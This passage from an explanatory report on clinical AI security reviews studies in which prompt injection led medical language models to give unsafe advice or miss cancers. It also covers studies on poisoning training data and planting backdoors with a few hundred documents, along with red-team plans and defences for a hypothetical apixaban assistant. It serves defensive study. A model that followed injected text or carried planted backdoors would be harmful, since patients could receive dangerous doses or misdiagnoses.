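*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, using simulated patients who asked for advice. The 12 scenarios ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. The researchers ran each scenario on each model three times with the attack and three times without it. In the attack runs, software added the attacker's text to the patient's message partway through the conversation.

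The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 controls (3.7%). All six failed attacks were against Claude-3-haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three runs. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

The researchers then tried a refined attack on three larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in five of five runs with GPT-5, five of five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and no control run was unsafe. The attack can therefore work on these models, but so few runs give only a rough idea of how often. Even five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

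In Lee and colleagues' study, the attacker could alter what the patient sent, for example through a malicious browser extension. This gives an attacker more control than placing one letter among hundreds of pages in a chart, so the 94% figure is a poor estimate for the apixaban assistant.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*), tested an attacker who was even better placed and could put malicious text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see. A dishonest or hacked supplier could do this. They tested the models on 200 notes from the same Boston hospital database that VeriFact used. One attack aimed to make the model recommend ibuprofen with warfarin, an older anticoagulant, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding.

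The share of answers recommending the drug pair rose from 1% to 61% with GPT-4o, from 0.5% to 81% with GPT-4 and from 3% to 86% with Llama-3.3 70B. Another attack cut GPT-4o's recommendations of a COVID-19 vaccine from 88% to 6%. These rates are less surprising given that developers train models to obey the system prompt. The medical model PMC-Llama 13B was among the least affected, recommending the drug pair in only 11% of attacked cases. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its poor ability to follow instructions.

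Images can carry injected text too. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and tissue samples, to test models that read both images and text. They carried out 594 attacks intended to make the models report that nothing was wrong. Some attacks used writing in the image that a human viewer would hardly notice.

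| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

Even without an attacker, the figures in the first column are a reason not to use these models for cancer diagnosis. All four models are now old.

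There is less evidence on models from 2026. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and other models on exam-style questions with a false cue added, and accuracy fell well below normal. True cues raised every model's accuracy above 88%. A model that ignored added context would resist the false cues but would not benefit from a specialist's correct advice.

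Outside medicine, *INFUSE* (2026) tested indirect injection on general-purpose agents, which carry out tasks with other software, and judged 19.6% of attacked runs compromised. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 3.2%, but a spending cap had cut its runs short, so the figure is not evidence of resistance. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%) on industrial paperwork such as customs forms and safety sheets. Attacks that aimed to falsify content worked best, succeeding in 74% to 97% of trials depending on the task. An attack that produced a false dose would be of this type, but results from industrial paperwork are only weak evidence about patient charts.

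All these attacks took place in experiments. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's templates for threats and incidents also use invented scenarios to illustrate injection, such as a clinical chatbot that gives harmful advice. None of this material documents a real attack on a hospital's decision support model, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. A successful injection would look like an ordinary prescribing error, and few hospitals would think to examine the referral letter. The council's template for reports to a hospital's board includes a summary of attempted prompt injections, but staff can report only the attempts they notice.

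### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attacked trials in which the attack achieves its goal. Studies define both the trials and the goal differently, so their percentages are hard to compare.

Suppose the apixaban assistant answers questions about 100 invented charts, first without an attack and then with an altered letter in each chart. Without the letter, it gives the right dose for 90. With the letter, 60 of those 90 answers stay right, 24 change to the attacker's dose and 6 change to another wrong dose. The other 10 answers are wrong both times.

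| What counts as success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer changes to the attacker's target | 24 / 90 | 27% |
| A right answer changes to any wrong answer | 30 / 90 | 33% |
| Any wrong answer while under attack | 40 / 100 | 40% |

Sakib and colleagues use the first definition for their multiple-choice tests. It is the strictest of the three, but it excludes six patients in the example who would also get a wrong dose. The third definition includes errors the assistant would have made anyway. *LongPIBench* (2026), a test of injection in long documents, therefore also runs each task without an attack to measure how often the model still produces the attacker's result. Clusmann and colleagues' rate is roughly the increase in missed cancers.

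A success rate also counts trivial and dangerous changes equally. *MPIB* (2026), a medical benchmark run on 13 models, rates the harm in each answer and reports severe cases separately. Moderate cases made up a larger share of the failures when the attack came through retrieved documents than when it came directly. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate could miss this difference and fix the wrong problem first.

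### Planning a red-team test

A red-team plan for the apixaban assistant might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Apixaban assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets to protect | The dose on the screen, the open chart, the standing instructions |
| Entry points | Faxed letters, patient intake forms, PDFs, records from other hospitals, the doctor's question |
| Harmful outcomes | A wrong dose, a missing interaction warning, a false reason to withhold treatment, another patient's details in the answer |
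| Test cases | 100 invented charts with doses agreed by two pharmacists, each with an unaltered and an altered letter |
| Repeated runs | Ten runs of each version |
| Severity score | 0 for no harm to 4 for a life-threatening error |
| Retesting | After any change to the model, prompt, retrieval or fax conversion, and at least once a year |

The testers should send the letters through the fax system and the text converter, because pasting them straight into the model would skip steps that could remove or garble the text. They also need a copy of the system with invented patients, so that no planted letter ends up in a real chart.

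Pharmacists and doctors have to help write the test cases because a security tester may not recognise a dangerous answer. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a test of attacks on a healthcare agent, built its own attack set partly because general-purpose tests can miss outputs that break no policy but are clinically dangerous. Clinicians can also suggest harms in both directions. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* covered both by testing attacks on video clips with and without bleeding. An attack that lowers the apixaban dose for a patient who needs 5 mg could lead to a stroke.

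The clinicians who score severity shouldn't know which answers came from attacked charts, because they may judge a familiar error more harshly when they expect an attack. Testing unaltered letters also shows how much of the danger comes from the assistant itself. In Lee and colleagues' opioid scenarios, the assistant repeated mildly inappropriate advice at the follow-up turn in 10 of 36 control conversations, which involved no attack.

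The Health Sector Coordinating Council says that high- and critical-risk systems "should" undergo AI red teaming, separately from ordinary tests of network security. (The guide carries the date May 2026, but Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) gives 1 June as its publication date.) The scope covers seven questions:

- Can someone craft inputs that manipulate the outputs?
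- Does the system resist prompt injection?
- Can users get around its safety controls?
- Can queries extract training data or patient information?
- Can an attacker make the model produce harmful clinical recommendations?
- Can someone reconstruct sensitive features of the training data from the outputs?
- Can the system reach data or other systems beyond its authorised scope?

The guide recommends testing high-risk systems, such as the apixaban assistant, before first use, after material model updates and at least once a year. "Material model updates" is too narrow a trigger, because a new fax converter or a change to the search can let through text that the old version blocked, even when the model stays the same.

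Hospitals can run the tests themselves, hire a specialist firm or require an independent report from the vendor. The guide suggests that hospitals with few resources rely mainly on vendor reports and add their own tests of local connections and injection routes. This division makes sense because the vendor can't test how a particular hospital's faxes enter the chart. Between full tests, a hospital could add a few letters containing hidden instructions to its weekly fixed questions, which might reveal that an unannounced model update has weakened the defences.

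### What no successes in 100 tests would mean

Suppose the red team runs 100 independent tests and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

The upper 95% confidence limit is the attack success rate *p* at which the chance of no successful attacks in 100 charts falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%. The test result would therefore be consistent with an attack that works on 3 charts in 100. If the attack worked on 1% of charts, the assistant would still pass the test 37% of the time.

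Even a 3% success rate matters because an attacker can try more than once. If 50 altered letters each have an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

The calculation depends on the tests being independent. If the assistant always responds to a given chart in the same way, running each of ten charts ten times gives only ten independent results, not 100, and the upper limit is about 26%. Repeated runs show whether an attack works every time or only occasionally, but they can't replace testing more charts and more varied attacks. *Why Trust Your Agent?* used 20 scenarios for each route of attack and ran each once per model and workflow. Even if none of the 20 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

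The confidence limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. In Sakib and colleagues' experiments with a multi-agent medical system, the best existing defence against each attack stopped both attacks that gave the model instructions, but a note citing a false expert consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with one underlying model and 44% with the other. A red team that had tested only instructions would have reported an attack success rate near zero, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would have made that result look more convincing without revealing the false-consensus attack.

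### Defences and their limits

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide says that controls against prompt injection "must" include cleaning inputs, protecting the standing instructions, checking outputs, and separating instructions from data. Sakib and colleagues compared seven existing defences with their own on 591 medical licensing exam questions. Each attack added one passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight attacks gave instructions and six used persuasion. The table shows the attacks' success rates against MDAgents, a system in which a single LLM agent answers simple cases and teams of agents discuss complex ones.

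| Defence | Success with Qwen3.8-27B | Success with Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2, a detector | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspect text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection | Not tested | 54.7% |
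| Sakib and colleagues' defence | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Markers placed around the record to separate instructions from data made no useful difference here. That fits with how LLMs work, since a marker may show that a passage is data but doesn't indicate that the passage is wrong. Special training barely helped either, and without an attack the trained model's accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary model.

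Screening did better, but it works only if the detector recognises an injection. PromptArmor flagged none of the texts from two other benchmarks, which used persuasion. In this comparison, a flagged record got no answer. That is safer than giving a wrong dose, but it lets an attacker disable the assistant for a patient. The two detectors did not reduce accuracy on clean exam questions, but their false-alarm rate could be much higher on real letters, where instructions such as "stop ibuprofen" are normal.

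Hospitals can also have a model paraphrase the input before the main model reads it. Yang and colleagues found that this cut the success rate of their prompt attacks by an average of 33 percentage points with GPT-4o, but only about 6 with Llama-3.3. To guard against hidden system prompts, they recommend making every prompt visible to users. Busy doctors won't read them, but the hospital's pharmacists and security staff could review them before launch and after each change.

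Restricting the assistant's tools limits the harm an injection can do, though it doesn't make the injection less likely to work. The apixaban assistant can only read one chart and one guideline and display text, so an injected sentence could make it display the wrong dose but not place an order or send the chart elsewhere. The hospital could also limit where injected text can enter. *Why Trust Your Agent?* tested a redesigned workflow in which the server built the prompt without any fields from the user's device, so instructions could no longer get in through altered requests. The hospital could do the same for a simple "suggest dose" button, but an assistant that takes typed questions would still have to accept text from the doctor's device.

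Output checks work best when they don't use the injected text as input. The apixaban formula uses only structured data, so it blocks a 5 mg dose no matter how persuasive the letter was, but many clinical questions have no such formula.

A second model that reads the same material is much weaker protection. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first answer, but this did not help Claude-3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. A prompt demanding ethical behaviour did cut successful attacks on Claude-3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Sakib and colleagues saw a similar problem in MDAgents with Llama, because a majority vote can't correct an error that the same passage has caused in most of the agents. Without an attack, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer for about one record in five. With the injected passage, this happened for almost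 two-thirds of the records, nearly always with the attacker's answer.

### Checking judgements against the patient's findings

The same models usually rejected the injected text when Sakib and colleagues asked them to compare it with the patient's findings in a separate step. Among records where the attack had worked, they rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases. The defence published in October 2026 uses this difference. It runs after the system has given its first answer:

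1. A small LLM labels each sentence in the record as an observation or an interpretation. Observations are symptoms, examination results and test results. Interpretations are diagnoses, recommendations and instructions.
2. A second LLM decides whether any interpretation supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, an LLM compares each interpretation with the observations and with its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's answer.
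4. Software removes the interpretations that fail, and the system answers again from what remains. If none fails, the first answer stands.

In the apixaban case, the patient's age, weight and creatinine are observations, and the letter's sentence recommending the full dose is an interpretation. Since the assistant answered 5 mg, the defence would check that sentence. A model that has learned the drug label's dosing rule should reject it, because any two of the three conditions are enough for the lower dose and this patient meets all three. Without this separation, the letter could serve as evidence for itself. When the researchers skipped the labelling step, the false expert consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

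Across the systems tested on the exam questions, the defence cut attack success from 22–61% to 4–7%, while accuracy without an attack changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. It also worked with a medical model, MedGemma-27B, in a smaller test of 100 cases. It did less well on free-text recommendations, which are closer to what a hospital assistant produces. With Qwen, the share of harmful answers from MDAgents fell from 26.5% to 14.1%, although this measure includes any harmful answers the system would have given without an attack.

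Most failures came from the third step. In records where the attack had worked, the first step labelled the injected text correctly 97% of the time, the second sent 96% of these records on for checking, and the third rejected the text in 87%. If each percentage applies to the records the previous step handled correctly, the defence catches about 81% of otherwise successful attacks.

Attackers who knew how the defence worked succeeded in 3–14% of cases, down from 19–52% without it. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times succeeded in 27–35% of cases, down from 54–84%. Someone faxing a hospital wouldn't normally see the assistant's answer, but a member of staff might, and so might an attacker who practised on a copy of the same product.

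The defence's checker removed correct advice that the model could not confirm from its own knowledge. Without an attack, the defence changed accuracy only slightly, but the exam questions contained few expert opinions for it to remove. The researchers therefore added true notes supporting the right answer. With Qwen, these notes raised MDAgents' accuracy from 89% to 98%, and the defence reduced it to 93%. On the hardest questions, the notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence reduced it to 52%.

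This could be a serious problem in a hospital, where doctors ask for a specialist's opinion because they don't know the answer. A haematologist may have a good reason to recommend an unusual apixaban dose, but the checker might delete the recommendation as unsupported. Flagging the sentence to the doctor and showing who wrote it would be safer than removing it silently. The hospital could also give the checker approved reference material, as Sakib and colleagues suggest, provided nobody has tampered with it.

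The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records at public prices, but checking a real chart would cost more because the small model makes one call per sentence, and years of notes contain far more sentences than an exam question. Real charts may also contain contradictory findings spread over many notes, which would make the comparison harder. Sakib and colleagues did not test real patient records, commercial models or attacks optimised with access to the defence's own models.

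The defence also treats every observation as true. Suppose the letter gives a false weight of 71 kg and a false creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, without recommending a dose. The patient would then appear to meet only the age condition, so the defence could treat those values as support for 5 mg. The dose formula would still catch the error because it takes both values from structured data rather than the letter. If a finding appears only in a letter, such as a heart scan at another hospital, someone would have to confirm it with that hospital.

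## How can poisoned data be prevented or found?

Reference material protects a patient only if it is correct. Suppose someone edits the hospital's anticoagulant guideline so that the lower apixaban dose applies only to patients who meet all three conditions, when the label requires any two. An 84-year-old who weighs 57 kg and has normal creatinine would then get 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg, and the assistant would cite the hospital's own guideline. A test that used only the chart of the 82-year-old in the earlier example would miss the error, because she meets all three conditions and would still get the right dose.

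The edit could be an attack or a pharmacist's mistake. Most of the defences help with both, because they depend on knowing what changed and where the change came from.

### Four places where bad data can enter

The vendor first trains an LLM on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can try to influence this stage, called pretraining, by publishing false pages that the vendor's software may collect. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's own discharge summaries. Some developers also retrain a model on clinicians' feedback, such as ratings and corrections. In RAG, bad text can reach the model without any training, through a guideline or note that the search fetches.

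| Entry point | What the hospital can inspect | What it usually can't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's training data | The finished model's answers, and any account of the data that the vendor gives | The data |
| Local fine-tuning | Every example taken from its own records | The data behind the model it started from |
| Clinician feedback | Every rating and correction, if it keeps the log | Feedback from other hospitals |
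| Documents fetched by RAG | Every guideline in the library, and every change to it | Whether an outside letter in a chart is true |

Corruption is easiest to undo in the guideline library. Once staff restore the right text and the search stops returning old copies, the next answer will not contain the error. Deleting a bad example from a training set does not change a model that has already learned from it, so the hospital has to retrain the model or return to an older version.

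Building a model in-house does not remove the risk of poisoned data. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, points out that staff with routine access to records could insert bad examples, and that most in-house projects start from someone else's pretrained model. Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, makes inspection harder because each hospital sends only its changes to the model, and nobody outside that hospital can read the examples behind them.

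Retraining a model on user feedback needs care because few users give it. At Stanford, about 5% of ChatEHR's users rate an answer, so a model retrained on those ratings would reflect the views of a small and possibly unusual group. Software that counts every accepted answer as correct can also corrupt the data without any attacker. If an assistant gives 5,000 answers, 2% of them wrong, and doctors accept half of the wrong ones, the retraining set will contain 50 errors labelled as correct.

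A faulty laboratory feed can do more damage than that. Suppose a hospital retrains its sepsis model on two years of creatinine results, and one of its five equally busy laboratories reported results in the wrong unit for two of those months. Of 600,000 results, 10,000 (one in 60) would be wrong. Repairing the feed corrects the input for later patients, but the retrained model still reflects the bad values. Someone who checks each laboratory's monitoring charts before the retraining should notice an error this large.

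### False medical text in a public training set

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the vendor's data in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*). They took The Pile, a public dataset for training LLMs, replaced some of its text with false medical articles, and examined the resulting models.

According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5, an older LLM, write false articles about them. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with these articles. The models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects the articles did not cover. The researchers then reduced the amount of false text to find how little would still have an effect.

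Poisoning just 0.001% of the training tokens, the smallest share in the abstract, made the models more likely to spread medical errors. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The attack used 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

The size of that effect is hard to judge without the clean model's error rate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at 0.001% poisoning, but this may not be the same measure. If it is, and the 4.8% is a relative increase, the clean model was wrong about 6.7% of the time. If the increase is in percentage points, the clean model was wrong about 2% of the time, and the attack roughly tripled its error rate.

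The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical LLMs. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o versions fine-tuned on poisoned medical examples scored close to clean versions on three standard sets of medical questions.

A vendor's benchmark results are almost no evidence that its training data were clean, because a benchmark can miss a dangerous fault. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 10 of them about anticoagulants, and the model normally gets 800 right. If poisoning makes it fail five more of the anticoagulant questions, its score falls from 80% to 79.5%. The standard error of such a score is about 1.3 percentage points, so nobody would notice the drop.

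TechSpot reports that neither changing the prompts nor further training on instructions repaired the poisoned models. Alber and colleagues had more success screening the output. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks the stated relationships between them against a biomedical knowledge graph. It caught 91.9% of harmful content in a simulation, and NYU Langone, the health system behind the study, says it runs in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware.

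Alber and colleagues also give an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content that a screen catches (*R*) with the share of its flags that are correct (*P*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An F1 of 0.857 and a recall (*R*) of 0.919 imply a precision (*P*) of about 0.80, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. As with sepsis alerts, the proportion of false alarms would probably be much higher where true cases are rarer. If half of the test items were harmful (an assumption for illustration), the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, about 24 of every 25 flags would be false in a hospital where 1% of statements are harmful. A screen like this is better suited to investigating a suspect model than to interrupting doctors throughout the day. It is also unlikely to catch a wrong apixaban dose, because the right dose depends on three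 facts about one patient, not on a general relationship between a drug and a disease.

### Do 100 to 500 samples suffice?

Abtahi's review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (*JMIR*) makes the more alarming claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, however large its training set. Its opening example is a hypothetical radiology model that misses early lung cancers in some groups of patients because an insider added about 250 bad images to a million. The claim rests on five earlier papers, none of them a study of clinical decision support.

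One of the five, from 2023, used 100 poisoned examples to make T5, a general language model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Another, also from 2023, corrupted the human ratings used to train chatbots. For systems that read scans, the review cites a 2019 paper and lists its conditions as standard image collections and "some medical imaging datasets". The review's row on vision transformers, a newer type of image model, cites a 2018 paper, which predates those models by about two years.

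The fifth paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), is the main support for the words "however large". The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They tested a backdoor, a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Their backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

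Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Larger models got more clean text, as is normal, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

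Poisoning at the lower end of the *JMIR* range did not work in the largest experiment the range is based on. The figure of 100 seems to come from the T5 study, which poisoned a later stage of training and had a different goal. The *JMIR* review also explains the fixed number by repetition, since 250 samples shown three to five times give 750 to 1,250 exposures. That doesn't fit the pretraining experiment, where each poisoned document appeared about once.

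Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a hospital might do itself. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

None of these experiments tested a medical task or established whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers continued pretraining on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened. In its own account of the study, Anthropic calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and says earlier work found more complex behaviours harder to plant. Current commercial models probably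 have far more than 13 billion parameters, a range the researchers did not test.

A fixed number may also not apply to false medical facts. Clean training data contains many true statements about vaccines that could counteract a false one, so the false statement's share of the text on that subject may matter. It has almost nothing to counteract a rare trigger, because ordinary text never mentions the trigger. Alber and colleagues apparently assumed that the share matters when they estimated the cost of attacking a larger model. TechSpot quotes their figure of 40,000 articles for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data. Planting the same false dose in training sets of several sizes would show whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned articles or their share of the data.

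The *JMIR* review is more cautious in its tables than in its abstract. It rates its confidence in each of eight attack scenarios and reserves "high" for those that health care evidence directly supports. Five scenarios are rated medium, three low and none high. The scenarios are not documented incidents, so the review's estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is based on expert judgement.

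A hospital can reasonably conclude that a large training set does not protect against a simple backdoor, but the evidence doesn't establish how many samples would corrupt a clinical model. Anthropic's more useful point for defenders is that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, rather than by how many examples they needed.

### Looking for corruption in a finished model

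If the hospital has an earlier version of the model that it trusts, it can give both versions the same questions and have pharmacists read the answers that differ. This works well for a change that affects many patients, such as the altered apixaban rule. The earlier version has to predate the bad data, because if both versions learned from the same false articles, they may agree on the wrong answer.

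Targeted tests make the comparison more sensitive. The hospital could write 200 questions on the drugs where an error can kill, instead of including 10 anticoagulant questions among 1,000. These questions would cover patients on either side of every cutoff. For apixaban, they would include patients with none, one, two and all three of the conditions, with every possible pair represented. The invented 84-year-old would be included because she has exactly two.

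A model with a backdoor can pass all these tests because testers don't know the trigger. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to their triggers, the fine-tuned models nearly always behaved normally, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would still have seen nothing unusual. In a hospital, the trigger could be an ordinary feature of some patients' records. Testing across patient groups, drugs and styles of note makes finding the trigger more likely but can't cover every combination.

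Abtahi's review proposes watching for disagreement between models from different vendors, using a framework called MEDLEY. Each model answers the same case separately, and the software keeps the minority answers instead of taking a vote. If one vendor's model disagrees with the others about a particular group of patients, staff investigate that model. If all the current models agree but differ from their older versions, medical practice has probably changed.

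The hospital should compare disagreements between the models by drug and patient group, because the total alone would be little help in detecting poisoning. Expert radiologists disagree on roughly 3–5% of cases, according to the review. If two models disagreed on 4% of 5,000 questions a year, the hospital would expect about 200 disagreements, and the total would often vary by about 14 by chance. Ten more caused by poisoning would be too few to notice in the total. But if all ten concerned a drug that came up in 100 questions, disagreements about that drug would rise from about 4 to 14, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

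MEDLEY is so far only a proposal. The review labels every configuration "unvalidated" and gives no figures for false alarms or cost. As with any second model, MEDLEY's models may share an error if they were trained on the same web pages or retrieve the same altered guideline.

### Controlling changes to documents and models

There is little evidence on poisoned RAG libraries in medicine, but a study from the Mount Sinai health system in New York tested how LLMs respond to false text in their prompts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI repeats lies* describes the study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The researchers ran more than a million prompts on nine leading LLMs. Some prompts contained real discharge summaries with one fake recommendation added, and several models treated the falsehoods as genuine medical guidance. A RAG assistant would have the same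 problem whenever its search retrieved a false passage.

Controlling what enters the library is safer than relying on the model to detect errors. Each guideline needs a named owner. When someone proposes a change, software can show the old and new wording side by side, and a pharmacist who did not write the change can approve or reject it. A change from "any two" to "all three" is obvious side by side, but someone reading the whole guideline could easily miss it. After approval, the hospital should rerun the test questions that depend on that document.

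RAG software usually splits documents into passages and stores them in a separate index for searching. If staff replace a guideline but don't update the index, the assistant may go on fetching the withdrawn version. Even an accurate copy can become harmful with age. TechSpot notes that the medical literature contains treatments that have since been replaced by better ones. Giving every document an expiry date would force someone to review it.

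Digital signatures protect the approved version from later tampering. Software calculates a hash, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. It uses the approver's secret key to turn the hash into a signature that others can verify but can't forge without the key. The assistant's software checks the signature before loading the guideline and rejects the file if the check fails. Versioned storage keeps each approved release, so staff can see which text was in use on a given day and restore it.

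The same precautions apply to training sets and to the model file. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts in a model by altering it directly rather than its training data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study in breast cancer, describes an earlier demonstration called PoisonGPT. Its makers edited an open model to spread misinformation on chosen subjects and put it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to show how easily a user might download it. A hospital that downloads a model should check that the file carries the developer's valid signature, or at least matches a hash the developer published elsewhere.

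A valid signature only shows that the file has not changed since someone signed it. If the pharmacist approved the wrong apixaban rule, or the developer trained the model on false articles, the signature will still be valid.

### Random audits and provenance

A hospital or vendor can also have people read a random sample of the training data. Suppose a set of one million documents contains 250 bad ones, as in the *JMIR* review's opening case, and auditors read 1,000. They can expect to draw 0.25 bad documents on average. The chance of drawing at least one is

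1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22,

or 22%. In the other 78% of audits, the sample contains nothing bad, and the auditors may report that the data look clean.

The result depends heavily on the size of the dataset:

| Documents in the set, 250 of them bad | Chance that an audit of 1,000 includes a bad one | Audit needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | About 120 |
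| 100,000 | 92% | About 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 22% | About 12,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.5% | About 120,000 |

Sampling is thus a reasonable check on a small local fine-tuning set. It becomes less practical as the set grows, because auditors always have to read about 1.2% of the documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. If Souly and colleagues' finding holds more widely, an attacker does not need to poison more documents when the dataset is larger.

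These figures also assume that auditors recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise half, the 22% falls to about 12%. Bad documents may be hard to recognise. A fluent LLM wrote Alber and colleagues' false articles, and a bad example for a backdoor might look like an ordinary note with an odd phrase in it. At two minutes per document, reading 12,000 would take 400 hours, and the sample would include on average three of the 250 bad documents. Removing those three would help little, because 247 would remain.

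Provenance records help because bad documents usually have something in common. For each document, the record lists its source, its date, the person or system that added it, any later changes and the model versions trained on it. Suppose 50 hospitals each contributed 20,000 documents to the million, and all 250 bad ones came from one hospital. Auditors who find one bad document can look up its source and check that hospital's batch, where one document in 80 is bad. Reading about 240 documents from the batch gives them a 95% chance of finding another bad one. The group can then leave out the whole batch and retrain without identifying all 250.

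Checking provenance can also keep bad data out. A hospital can refuse documents of unknown origin and limit how many examples one account may add without review. It can also cap how much any one user's feedback influences the retraining set. With a commercial model, the hospital depends on what the vendor discloses, so the purchase contract should cover where the training data came from, how the vendor filtered them and whether it will report any corruption it discovers later.

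None of this proves that a document is true. Abtahi's review describes a scenario in which people attend real appointments and give false medical histories, which would enter the record with a genuine clinic, date and doctor attached. The review rates this scenario as low confidence and reports no known precedent. Finding such a campaign would mean comparing many patients' visits, and hospitals often avoid that kind of analysis for fear of breaking privacy law. In the review's interpretation, HIPAA and the EU's data protection law both allow it for legitimate security work, though a hospital would need a formal protocol and legal advice.

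Provenance more certainly helps with accidental corruption. If every creatinine result is stored with its laboratory and date, an analyst can select the 10,000 values from the faulty feed with one query, convert them to the right unit and retrain the sepsis model. If the retraining set contains only patient numbers and values, the analyst can remove the impossible results but may not be able to tell which of the rest came from the same feed.

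## How does patient data leak, and what prevents it?

An assistant can suggest the right apixaban dose and still expose the patient's data. The dose depends on only a few values, but the software may also handle her name, record number and pages of irrelevant notes. Every system that receives a copy of this text is another place it can leak from. The table lists five main routes and the controls for each.

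| Route | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Staff enter records into an unapproved tool | A doctor pastes a note into a chatbot on a phone | An approved alternative; data-loss prevention on hospital devices |
| A vendor keeps prompts and logs | The question stays on the vendor's server for a year | Retention terms in the contract; data minimisation |
| Retrieval fetches the wrong patient's data | The answer uses a creatinine from the patient in the next bed | Access limited to the clinician's own rights; session isolation |
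| A model reproduces its training data | A model tuned on hospital notes completes someone's history | De-identification; leakage tests before release |
| A connected tool receives the data | The assistant types the patient's details into a web search | Data minimisation; a short list of approved tools |

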